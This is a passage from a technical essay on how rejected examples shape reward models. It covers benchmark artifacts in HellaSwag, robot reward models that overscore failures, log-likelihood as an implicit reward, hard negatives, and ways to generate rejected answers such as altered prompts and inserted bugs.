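HellaSwag is particularly open to this. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) used a language model to write the wrong endings and a series of classifiers to select those that machines of the time found hard to detect. The right endings came from existing video descriptions and how-to articles. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the test questions. Gemini found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong options of 68.6% of questions but in only 24.1% of right options.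 In 85.1% of questions, at least one wrong option was utterly implausible, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car.

When Chizhov and colleagues deleted the question text or replaced it with meaningless filler, about 68% of the predictions by the models they tested stayed the same. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 87% on HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%. Mistral-7B reached 84.7% when it was trained on right answers and shown the questions. On GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, the approach without questions reached 93%.

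The rise from 84.7% to 96.3% on HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence that models learn judgement from wrong answers. The same doubt applies to the large gain on this test that Askell and colleagues found from pairs. In one of their experiments, preliminary training on human text paired with machine text helped much more on HellaSwag than preliminary training on pairs written entirely by humans. They suspected that this was because a machine wrote all of HellaSwag's wrong endings.

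Length also biases judges, even those that use the average log-likelihood. Later tokens have more context and are easier to predict, so longer endings tend to have a higher average. Chizhov and colleagues found that a small Llama model chose correctly 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest option and 59% otherwise. This bias may explain some of the apparent poor judgement of models trained only on good answers. Training on wrong examples can correct it if they have the right lengths.

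ARC-Challenge is less exposed to this problem because its questions come from school science tests rather than a generator, but such questions still contain clues. On MMLU, which draws on human exams, the model that Chandak and colleagues trained picked 39% of the right answers without seeing the questions, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options, it picked 41%, compared with 10% for guessing.

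In the experiment with three kinds of wrong answers, one kind came from other science questions. These options have the typical phrasing of a wrong option but no connection to the question beside them. If the negative head had learned only phrasing, they should have worked as well as wrong options from the same question. They worked less well, so part of the gain on ARC-Challenge must come from how the answer relates to the question. It is unclear how large that part is, because Hamdan and Yuret did not test their judge with the questions removed. They also tested it only on multiple-choice questions, whereas the free-form responses that a reward model usually scores are longer and go wrong in more ways.

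### Robot reward models built on successes

In robotics, the shortage of bad examples is a practical problem. Failed attempts take time on real hardware and can damage it, and researchers often discard them because they train robots to imitate experts. A reward model for robots typically receives a written instruction and a video of the robot's attempt, and scores each moment of the video. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that the shortage of failures leads reward models to give scores that are too high.

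The study tested three models. ReWind trained on expert demonstrations, with target scores that rise steadily from the start to the end of each one. Its only training examples of failure were altered videos of successes, with a target score of zero. Dopamine is a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, trained further on labels for how far a task has progressed. GVL prompts an existing vision-language model, here GPT-5, to analyse the frames and write the scores, without further training.

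The test videos came from RoboArena, a project in which people watch different robot policies attempt the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues added up each reward model's scores over a video and measured how often the model ranked two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator. Random guessing would score 0.5. The three models scored 0.72 to 0.77 on picking up and placing objects, 0.6 to about 0.65 on tasks such as pouring, and 0.52 to 0.62 on using tools.

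Individual videos show that the models reward movement towards the goal regardless of how the robot gets there. In one, the robot must lift a lid with two hands and set it down without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models continue to give high scores. In another, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWind keep rising.

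The drop in accuracy fits the argument but does not prove it. Harder tasks may be harder to judge for other reasons, such as small details in the video, and none of the three models had a counterpart trained on real failures. Still, ReWind's low accuracy suggests that altered videos of successes are not an adequate replacement for real failures.

The second experiment by Tian and colleagues comes closer to a test. They added failures to the instructions for GVL in three forms:

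- Short descriptions of common failures on the task, condensed from the evaluators' comments, made little difference.
- Descriptions together with images from real failed attempts improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures such as missing the object are easy to see.
- Descriptions, images and a score for each moment of a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use.

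RoboArena has no moment-by-moment scores, so the researchers had GVL produce ten sets of scores for a pair of attempts and kept a set whose totals agreed with the human preference. They then used the scores for the worse attempt as the example.

GPT-5 was given these failures in its prompt and was not trained on them. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can use examples of failure when it scores an attempt, but it doesn't show how much training on them would help. The most detailed examples also contained information from human preferences, so their benefit doesn't come from the failed behaviour alone.

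Tian and colleagues argue that robot failures add information even though vision-language models have already seen many accidents and failures on the web, because web data rarely show which robot behaviour people would penalise and how heavily. The failure of text descriptions in their experiment supports this. They also point out that human evaluators judge the same attempts well without information about force, touch and sound, so the lack of these signals is unlikely to explain the models' generous scores.

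Some researchers would rather have the reward model report its own uncertainty than collect dangerous failures. Tian and colleagues respond that developers can learn little about the false positive rate from successes alone, because a false positive is a failure that the model accepts. This is the most convincing of their replies, and it holds for any judge, because even developers who train without bad responses need some to measure how many the judge accepts. A final alternative is to write explicit rules for success that a program can check. Tian and colleagues consider such rules useful but hard to extend to everything that can happen in an open environment.

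### Likelihood as a ready-made reward

The opposing position is that a language model already contains a reward model, and that separate training on chosen and rejected responses is unnecessary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, give the theoretical argument. Before it produces probabilities, a language model assigns a number Q(s, a) to every possible next token a, given the text s so far. Define V(s) as the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all tokens. The probability π of a token then satisfies

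log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Li, Xu and colleagues treat Q as an estimate of the total future reward after choosing a token, which is how reinforcement learning uses the symbol. The reward for the token itself is the part of Q that the value of the next state, s′, does not account for:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When these rewards are added up over a response, each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the next token. With the value after the last token set to zero, the total is

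r(x, y) = log π(y | x) + V(x)

V(x) is another offset that depends only on the prompt, so ranking responses to one prompt by this reward is the same as ranking them by log-likelihood.

The algebra is correct, but likelihood measures quality only if the people who wrote the training text chose each response with a probability that rises exponentially with its true reward. This strong assumption is plausible for carefully chosen demonstrations, but much less so for the web, where a popular misconception can be more common than the correct explanation.

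Li, Xu and colleagues also prove that, with their scaling constant set to 1, the predicted probability that one response is preferred to another is off by at most Hε/2. Here H is the number of tokens, and ε is the largest difference between the model's log-probability for a token and the ideal writer's. For 500 tokens and an ε of 0.01, the limit is 2.5. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

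The experiments are more persuasive. On RM-Bench, which tests reward models on pairs of responses, the likelihood from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average accuracy of 70.2% across three levels of difficulty. The best of the trained reward models tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 70.1%. Likelihood was much better on chat, at 84.7% against 69.5%, and somewhat worse on mathematics, code and safety. On the hardest pairs it reached 49.4%, about the same as guessing, and the Skywork model did slightly worse. Three ways of prompting the same Qwen model for a verdict averaged between 44.2% and 64.6%, so its likelihoods contained information that its written verdicts didn't.

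Likelihood also depends on the instructions in the prompt. With a description of academic preferences in the prompt, the judge picked the preferred response in 76.9% of academic pairs but only 52.6% of entertainment pairs. A description of entertainment preferences raised accuracy on the entertainment pairs to 72.1%.

Li, Xu and colleagues also trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the likelihood that the original model assigned to each response as the reward. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. This gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because other researchers have found that Qwen's mathematics models can improve even with random rewards.

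Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) mention that finding and include a control for it in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward for each one is its likelihood under a second language model, which came from a different developer in most of the runs. Gorbett and Shirazi used prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, but discarded its responses and labels. The policies were small, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the second model was Google's Gemma-3n-E4B-it.

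Two other language models then compared the trained policies with the untrained ones on 805 prompts. The trained policies won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. For the control, Gorbett and Shirazi replaced the second model with one that had random parameters. The policy won 55.8% of comparisons against its untrained version with the random model, and 70.0% with the best real model. Most of the gain therefore depends on what the second model has learned.

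They also compared their method with direct preference optimisation, which uses rejected responses. When both policies started from the same model, the one trained on likelihood won 44.0% of comparisons against the one trained on preference pairs. They call this a match, but the likelihood policy lost. The gap is smaller in comparisons with a common reference model, where the starting model won 31.0%, the likelihood policy 36.2% and the preference policy 37.6%.

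Likelihood measures how expected a response is, not how good it is. In one of Gorbett and Shirazi's sample answers, the trained policy is asked whether Facebook changed its company name, and it answers "No" and then gives the new name. They acknowledge that longer training could push the policy towards the second model's style or a narrow range of outputs, though they saw neither.

This problem does appear in creative writing. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* that rewarding a model's own confidence drove the policy towards highly probable text, with less variety and less meaningful content. They instead reward text for being more probable under a specialist model than under a generalist one, with a further correction that depends on how probable the text is. Nobody has to label a response as bad, but the policy is trained to move away from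 the generalist's text, which plays a similar role to the negative head in Hamdan and Yuret's judge.

Bad text also enters these methods indirectly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3n-E4B-it are instruction-tuned models, which developers usually go on to train on human or machine preferences. Qwen2.5's developers did this with direct preference optimisation, so the likelihoods that matched a trained reward model already reflected rejected responses. Gorbett and Shirazi's reward also pulls the policy towards the second model's distribution, so the policy can gain the effects of preference training without being trained on any preference pairs itself.

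Pretraining also gives a language model information about bad answers. The web contains wrong answers followed by corrections, heavily downvoted posts, and program errors beside their fixes. No one labels these as rejected responses, but a model that predicts such text well has to learn what tends to surround good and bad answers. Instructions in the prompt can then make good answers more probable. This may be why likelihood works best where written examples of good and bad answers are plentiful. A strict test of learning from good answers alone would need a language model pretrained on text without bad answers, and none of these experiments used one.

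## How close the rejected answer should be to the chosen one

A reward model usually learns more from rejected answers that are plausible and resemble good ones but are wrong in some respect. In Hamdan and Yuret's test of three kinds of wrong answer, the judge learned most from wrong options that belonged to the same question. The advantage ends when two answers are so similar in quality that annotators can't reliably tell which is better.

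### Origins of the near miss

Winston's *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970) presented a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. Minsky and Papert explain how it worked in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971). The teacher first shows the program an arch, and the program stores a description in which two upright blocks support a third. The next scene is almost the same, but the uprights touch each other, and the teacher says that this is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds the contact, and adds a rule that the uprights must not touch. The teacher also rejects a third scene, in which the uprights don't support the top block, and the program adds a rule that they must.

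A heap of blocks differs from an arch in so many ways that a program learning to recognize arches couldn't tell which difference matters. A near miss avoids this problem because it differs from the concept in a single feature. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) applies the same principle to a benchmark for reward models that evaluate AI agents. Some of its rejected examples are records of an agent doing a task well, edited slightly to introduce one intended fault.

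A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so the answers in any one pair don't have to differ only in quality. Irrelevant differences, such as length, can still skew its scores unless they balance out across the pairs, and very different answers have more of them.

The other origin is contrastive learning, which trains a network to match related items and separate unrelated ones. A hard negative is an unrelated item that the network easily confuses with a related one. Li and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2021 that selected or blended hard negatives to improve how networks represent images. Contrastive learning can also use the other items in the same batch (the group of examples a model processes before each update) as negatives, so they don't have to be collected separately.

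### Rejected continuations from web text

Fan and colleagues used this supply in February 2026 to train reward models on mathematical web pages without any preference labels. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Join the pages into one long stream of text and cut it into sequences of 1,536 tokens.
2. Use the first 512 tokens of each sequence as the prompt and the other 1,024 as its continuation.
3. Take a batch of B sequences and score every prompt with every continuation, which gives a table of B × B scores.
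4. Treat each prompt's own continuation as the chosen response and the other B − 1 continuations as rejected responses.
5. Compute the Bradley–Terry loss for every chosen and rejected score in the same row, average the results, and update the model.

With xᵢ for a prompt and yᵢ for its own continuation, the loss is

loss = average over all i and all j ≠ i of −log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ) − r(xᵢ, yⱼ))

The researchers also added the penalty on large scores. A batch of size B has B(B − 1) comparisons, which is 56 for a size of 8, 240 for 16 and 992 for 32.

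Fan and colleagues call the rejected continuations near misses because they often share the topic, vocabulary and formatting of the true one. One page in their data has a problem about finding the height of a room from its floor dimensions and its diagonal. A continuation about the diagonals of another box could look right, and the model has to detect that it doesn't follow from this prompt. A continuation about light rays would be much easier to reject.

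The experiments varied the batch size and the way the text was cut, using a model with 3 billion parameters and a fixed budget of 11 million tokens. The table gives the gain on RewardBench 2, in percentage points, over the same model before this training.

| Batch size | Where the text may be cut | Mathematics | Safety | Other domains | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Anywhere | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
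| 16 | Anywhere | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| 32 | Anywhere | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| 32 | Between sentences only | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |

Larger batches helped, but this doesn't show that the number of rejected answers per chosen one was the reason. The budget of about 7,200 sequences allows roughly 900 updates with batches of 8, or 220 with batches of 32. The larger batch gave the model about four times as many comparisons in total, and each update averaged over about 18 times as many, so steadier updates could explain part of the gain.

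The last two rows are better evidence for near misses, because the gap is large and the batch size is the same. To cut only between sentences, the researchers had to discard many stretches of text, so the continuations in a batch came from different passages. When cuts could fall anywhere, many continuations came from the same context and were harder to tell apart. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference in gains to this. But when the cut falls in the middle of a sentence, the true continuation also completes that sentence. The model may have learned from that grammatical fit, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

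All the figures are also peaks, the best results at any point in training. With cuts between sentences, the overall gain of 0.8 points is smaller than the gain in any of the three groups of domains, so the peaks almost certainly come from different points in training. The score before training is also uncertain. For a model of this size, it averaged about 26% across five random seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.3% to 29.7%. The one-point difference between batches of 16 and 32 is therefore too small to interpret, but the difference between 0.8 and 7.7 points is harder to dismiss.

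Li and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with image captions, changing only the rejected ones. When every rejected caption described a different image, their scorer ranked 99% of its training pairs correctly but did worse on a benchmark than the untrained model, because it had learned differences in length and style. Rejected captions with one altered fact did improve the scorer. The same happened with generated pictures. When the rejected pictures were made for a different prompt, accuracy was 52.7%, below the 53.2% that always choosing the more common label would give. Accuracy rose to 56.0% when the rejected picture came from a slightly edited prompt and the same random seed.

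Fan and colleagues had success using continuations of other passages as rejected responses, but captions of other images did not work for Li and colleagues. This is probably because neighbouring stretches of a web page share a topic, while captions of different images usually describe unrelated things. Fan and colleagues also trained the whole network, whereas Li and colleagues trained only a linear layer.

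### How many rejected answers per chosen one

Several rejected answers can show different ways to be wrong, and they make it less likely that one accidental difference dominates, but only if the answers differ from one another.

The benefit also depends on how much the model has already learned. Fan and colleagues used batches of only 8 for an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, because it performed better from the start and gained little from extra comparisons. Li and colleagues compared each chosen caption with eight rejected ones at each step. Training on four times as many pairs, or for twice as many steps, changed their benchmark accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Their smallest scorer has 2,048 trainable weights, so it may have learned all it could from captions of this kind.

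In an experiment outside reward modelling, adding too many negatives made results worse. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write user profiles and rewards it according to how a judge ranks a list of candidates. Eight negatives in the list worked better than four, but sixteen worked worse than eight, apparently because the judge could not rank the longest lists reliably. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

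Developers can also get extra rejected answers from data they already have. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) studies models that score each step of a solution. Human labels yielded about 26,000 pairs of better and worse steps. The researchers raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as rejected candidates for the current step. A later step is on topic and may be true, but it comes too early. The researchers considered steps from other problems too easy to reject. However, a good solution can sometimes skip a step, so a rejected candidate may not be wrong.

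### When the difference becomes too small

Two answers can be close in wording or close in quality. A correct program and a copy with one bug are close in wording, but only the first works. Two competent essays may be equally good even if they have almost no sentences in common.

If the two responses are close only in wording, the label is clear and the main problem is that the update is weak. Xie and colleagues corrected this by giving such pairs more weight. If the responses are close in quality, the label is doubtful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators prefer the better response 95% of the time when the true rewards differ by 3, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Giving more weight to pairs that are close in quality would also give more weight to labeling errors.

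Many pairs contain two answers of similar quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from language models. In about half of the pairs, the two answers' ratings differ by less than one point.

They trained a policy rather than a reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). They divided the dataset into three groups by rating gap and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. The policy won most often against a reference model after training on the largest gaps and least often after training on the smallest. However, pairs with small gaps did help when the researchers trained the policy to imitate the chosen responses and left out the rejected ones. This suggests that the chosen responses in those pairs were worth learning from even though the comparisons were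 not.

One reason for the poor results with DPO doesn't apply to reward models. Pang and colleagues point to a known problem in which training on similar responses lowers the policy's probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. That harms a policy, which has to write responses like the chosen one. A reward model can lower both scores without changing their ranking, because only the margin between them matters. Doubtful labels, however, are a problem for both policies and reward models.

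Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, also studied policies, here on mathematics problems. They estimate how useful a pair is at a given moment in training with the formula

usefulness = (1 − p)² / (p(1 − p) + ε)

Here p is the probability that the policy's implied scores assign to the labelled order, and ε is a small constant to prevent division by zero. The numerator is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. The denominator is largest at p = 0.5, where the policy scores both responses equally and the gradient changes fastest. Ignoring ε, the usefulness is 9 when p is 0.1, 1 when p is 0.5, and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Wu and colleagues found that pairs in the unstable region produced unusually large gradients in 21% of the steps that included them, compared with 5% for the pairs their method kept.

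By this measure, the best pairs are those the model confidently ranks the wrong way round. In mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, such a ranking is probably the model's mistake. In a dataset of human preferences, the label could just as well be wrong, so choosing pairs this way would be riskier for most reward models.

The distinction between wording and quality also helps explain why other researchers make wrong answers more similar to right ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a language model to write well-formatted solutions with plausible reasoning but an incorrect result, and uses them as rejected responses in DPO. It argues that this teaches a policy finer distinctions than trivially wrong answers do. These pairs are hard because the solutions look alike, but the final answer still shows which one is worse.

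### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Still, small differences in quality may be the ones a reward model most needs to learn. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that once developers train a policy on a reward model's scores, errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most harm.

In one theoretical setup, the starting policy's responses are placed on a scale of true quality from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model scores them over the same range but may put them in the wrong order. In theory, training with the usual penalty on drift from the starting policy multiplies each response's probability by an amount proportional to exp(u/β), where u is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for the highest-scoring response is about 22,000 times the multiplier for the lowest-scoring one. About 63% of the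 trained policy's responses then come from the tenth that the reward model scores highest, and less than 1% come from the half it scores lowest.

The win rate is the probability that a response from the trained policy is better than a random one from the starting policy. Zhang and colleagues show that it equals

win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du

where q(u) is the true quality of the response with score u. For β = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

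| How the reward model orders the responses | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 90.0% |
| The worst half in reverse, the rest correctly | 89.8% |
| The best half in reverse, the rest correctly | 59.5% |

The policy drifts equally far from its starting point in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from where the errors are.

Bad rejected answers may still be necessary. In the second row of the table, bad responses swap places with one another but never receive a high score. The exponential weight depends on the score, not on true quality, so a terrible response that scores near 1 would do more harm than a merely good one with the same score. A reward model has to keep terrible responses out of the top scores as well as order the responses that belong there. The analysis also assumes that responses of equal quality always receive equal scores, which rules out a reward model that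 favors length or style.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric, compared two responses, and added criteria to distinguish them. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "excellent" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For one medical question, GPT-4.1 compared two excellent responses and added a criterion that only one of them met, which was to mention the need for urgent imaging.

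The researchers then measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of responses, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. They also trained a policy on each rubric and compared each policy with the stronger model.

| Responses compared to refine the rubric | Agreement on stronger pairs | Agreement on weaker pairs | Policy win rate, health | Policy win rate, finance |
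|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One excellent pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four excellent pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four excellent pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Agreement can fall below 50% because ties count as errors. One excellent pair improved the ranking of strong responses more than one good pair did, but the good pair helped more with weak responses. The policies followed the first pattern, which fits the theory. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so part of the improvement may reflect its preferences.

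The evidence for ordinary reward models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues also added 5,000 responses from other models to the training data of a Bradley–Terry reward model, alongside 5,000 from the policy, but this did not make it any better at guiding the policy. They warn that a reward model can learn superficial features from such responses, whereas a rubric restricts it to stated criteria. They note that other teams have successfully trained Bradley–Terry models on responses from other sources, but with as many as 20 million examples.

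### Mixing and ordering easy and hard pairs

A mixture is a reasonable default, since good pairs and excellent pairs improved different parts of the rubrics' judgement. Li and colleagues also kept 15% of their rejected captions easy by taking them from other images. In the experiment on user profiles, making four of the eight negatives hard instead of two produced most of the gain. Making six hard didn't improve results further, and made them slightly worse on most measures. The researchers chose hard negatives by their similarity to the right item, and they suspect that similarity becomes unreliable when used too heavily. The best proportion for a reward model could be different.

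There is some evidence that policies benefit from a curriculum, which starts with easy pairs and moves to harder ones. Pang and colleagues got better results from sorting pairs by rating gap, largest first, than from a random order. Wu and colleagues increase the share of hard pairs during training because a pair's usefulness changes as the policy learns. When they ranked 4,134 pairs by usefulness early and late in training, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5, so an order fixed in advance can become outdated.

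Li and colleagues trained reward models on pairs ordered from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and neither order changed benchmark accuracy by more than 1.4 points. Order could have little effect on their linear scorer because, with a fixed penalty, it has only one best set of weights, which training can reach from any starting point. Training that updates a reward model's whole network isn't guaranteed to reach the same weights from every starting point, so early pairs could have a lasting effect on the features the model learns.

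## Where rejected answers come from

How closely a rejected answer resembles the chosen one depends largely on how developers obtain it. They can sample several answers and pick out the bad ones, have a model answer a slightly different prompt, insert a fault into a good answer, or take an answer from another model. Suppose the prompt is "Pens cost $3 each, and every fourth pen is free. What do ten pens cost?" and the chosen response is "Two pens are free, so you pay for eight, which is $24." The four methods might give these rejected responses:

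| Method | Rejected response | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and checking | "One pen is free, so you pay for nine, which is $27." | The policy made a mistake of its own |
| Altered prompt | "Two pens are free, so you save $6." | A model correctly answered "How much does the offer save on ten pens?" |
| Editing | "Two pens are free, so you pay for eight, which is $26." | Someone changed one number in the chosen response |
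| Different policy | "You pay for 8 of the 10 pens, and 8 × $3 = $24." | Another model answered the same prompt |

The last response is correct. That can happen whenever a response's source alone determines its label.

### Sampling several answers and ranking or checking them

The most direct method is to sample several responses to a prompt from a policy and have people, a judge model or an automatic checker decide which are worse. The rejected responses then contain mistakes that a model actually makes, but the labels are only as reliable as the ranking or the check.

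In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) sampled a language model's solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. They chose a solution with the right final answer and rejected one with a wrong final answer. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write judgements of such pairs. Its overall score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 79.3, and its score on the reasoning category rose from 78.5 to 83.0. Its score on Chat Hard, a category in which the rejected responses are deceptively good, stayed at about 59.

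Sampling produces fewer rejected answers as the policy improves. If a policy is right 95% of the time and its attempts are independent, eight attempts at a problem will all be right about two thirds of the time. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, had this difficulty with easy problems. They score each step of a solution by how much it raises the probability of the right final answer compared with four wrong ones, which they sample from the model. When the model keeps answering correctly, they make wrong answers by rule instead, for example by swapping an operator or flipping a sign. Once the wrong answers exist, scoring takes 84% less time than the usual approach, in which a model finishes each partial solution several times to see how often it reaches the right answer.

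When a task has no known answer, attempts at it need to be ranked. *Aligning Agents via Planning* relies mainly on ranked samples for Plan-RewardBench, its benchmark of 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Several models attempted the same task, and three language-model judges scored each attempt from 1 to 5, with the median used as the attempt's score. When the judges' scores differed by two points or more, the attempt went through a further review, and the builders discarded cases that remained unclear. They then paired a high-scoring attempt with a lower-scoring one and kept the pair only if a separate, direct comparison gave the same order.

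In an audit of 291 of these pairs, two people independently picked the better trajectory. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People could therefore usually tell which trajectory was better, but these figures measure the two people's agreement with each other, not with the benchmark's labels.

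Most of the extra work is judging, which a mathematics problem with a known answer doesn't need. With ten attempts at a task, three judges for each attempt and one further check on each of five pairs, a developer needs 10 × 3 + 5 = 35 judge calls, not counting reviews.

### Answering an altered prompt

A developer can avoid ranking by making one response worse on purpose. The main method in *Self-Taught Evaluators* does this without human labels:

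1. Take a prompt that a person wrote. The researchers used 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. Have a language model answer it. This is the chosen response.
3. Ask the model to write a closely related prompt with a different meaning, and a good answer to that new prompt. This answer is the rejected response to the original prompt.
4. Show both responses to a judge in random order and sample 15 written judgements. Keep one that picks the chosen response, or drop the pair if none does.
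5. Train Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the judgements from step 4. Use the resulting judge for step 4 in the next round, and start the training again from the original Llama model.

The judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 83.9 after one round and 88.3 after five. The same model scored 85.6 when trained in a similar way on HelpSteer2, a dataset with about 10,000 human annotations.

Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, where the score rose from 58.9 to 84.2, and safety, where it rose from 69.2 to 91.5. Reasoning rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, and ordinary chat fell slightly. Many of the Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, an earlier benchmark whose rejected responses include answers to related instructions, so the judge had been trained on nearly the same kind of pair. On MT-Bench, which compares verdicts with human preferences, agreement rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. But accuracy on held-out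 HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, so the judge did learn something more general.

The choice of prompts also mattered. In a separate comparison, altering reasoning prompts gave a RewardBench score of 83.5, but altering coding prompts gave only 79.4, about the same as the sampled mathematics solutions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that altering prompts works better than sampling and checking.

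The label is wrong if the altered prompt is so close to the original that its answer suits both. Step 4 should remove such pairs, but it is a lenient filter. Suppose a pair is mislabelled and the judge agrees with the label only one time in ten. In 15 attempts, there is still a 79% chance that it agrees at least once. If it does, the pair stays in the training data with a written argument for the wrong verdict. A stricter filter would remove more of these pairs, but it would also remove correctly labelled pairs that are difficult for the judge.

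Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe a variant from the chip company NVIDIA that also checks the altered prompts. It uses two versions of the same language model, DeepSeek-V3 and its stronger successor, DeepSeek-V3-0324. The weaker one writes the good responses and the stronger one writes the bad responses:

- DeepSeek-V3 answers the original prompt, which gives the chosen response.
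- DeepSeek-V3 also rewrites the prompt. Its instructions ask for a related prompt whose correct answer looks as similar as possible to the correct answer to the original, but would be wrong for the original.
- A language model checks whether the two prompts ask the same thing, and answers yes or no.
- DeepSeek-V3-0324 answers the rewritten prompt, which gives the rejected response.

The stronger model writes the rejected response, so that response is likely to be at least as polished as the chosen one. The reward model therefore can't rely on fluency and has to check whether the response answers the prompt. If the stronger model wrote the chosen response instead, a reward model could often identify it by its fluency. Wang, Lee and colleagues consider it crucial that the stronger model writes the rejected response, because the pairs would otherwise be too easy. They also tried asking strong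 models directly for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work.

Their reward model trained on 82,000 pairs. About 46,000 came from two public datasets with human annotations, and the rest came from NVIDIA's own data, which included the generated pairs. The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, scored 95.15 on RewardBench. In their reward model experiments, they varied the underlying language model rather than the data, so the score doesn't show how much the generated pairs helped.

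Rejected responses may be as accurate as the chosen ones if they answer altered prompts or are taken at random from other prompts. If a prompt asks what eight pens cost at $3 each, such pairs can teach a reward model to give a low score to "you save $6", which doesn't answer the question, but they do little to teach it to give a low score to "$26", which is the wrong total.

### Editing a good answer to insert one fault

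Editing can target any kind of error, including wrong arithmetic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used it for CriticGPT, a language model that writes critiques of code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

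The reward model in this project learned to score critiques rather than code, so the altered programs were not rejected responses in the usual sense. For each altered program, the contractor ranked three critiques from language models and a fourth made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor knew where the bug was, so could more easily tell whether a critique had caught it. On unaltered code, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and training on those rankings produced worse critics.

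The same edits would suit a reward model for code, with the original program as the chosen response and the altered one as the rejected response. The label would be more certain than with most methods, because the altered program has any bugs that were in the original as well as the inserted one.

Real mistakes may differ from inserted ones. McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with bugs that people had reported in ChatGPT's code. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot, though this is partly because the reported bugs were all ones that someone had caught. Training on inserted bugs still carried over to natural ones. On code with reported bugs, CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than ChatGPT did.

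Skilled contractors are expensive, but programs and language models can also make edits. Plan-RewardBench uses both. Its rule-based edits, which produced 8% of the trajectories, follow templates such as these:

- drop a limit that the user set, such as a budget, or swap it for another
- introduce an arithmetic mistake
- replace a person, place or product with a similar one
- repeat a failed tool call without changing anything

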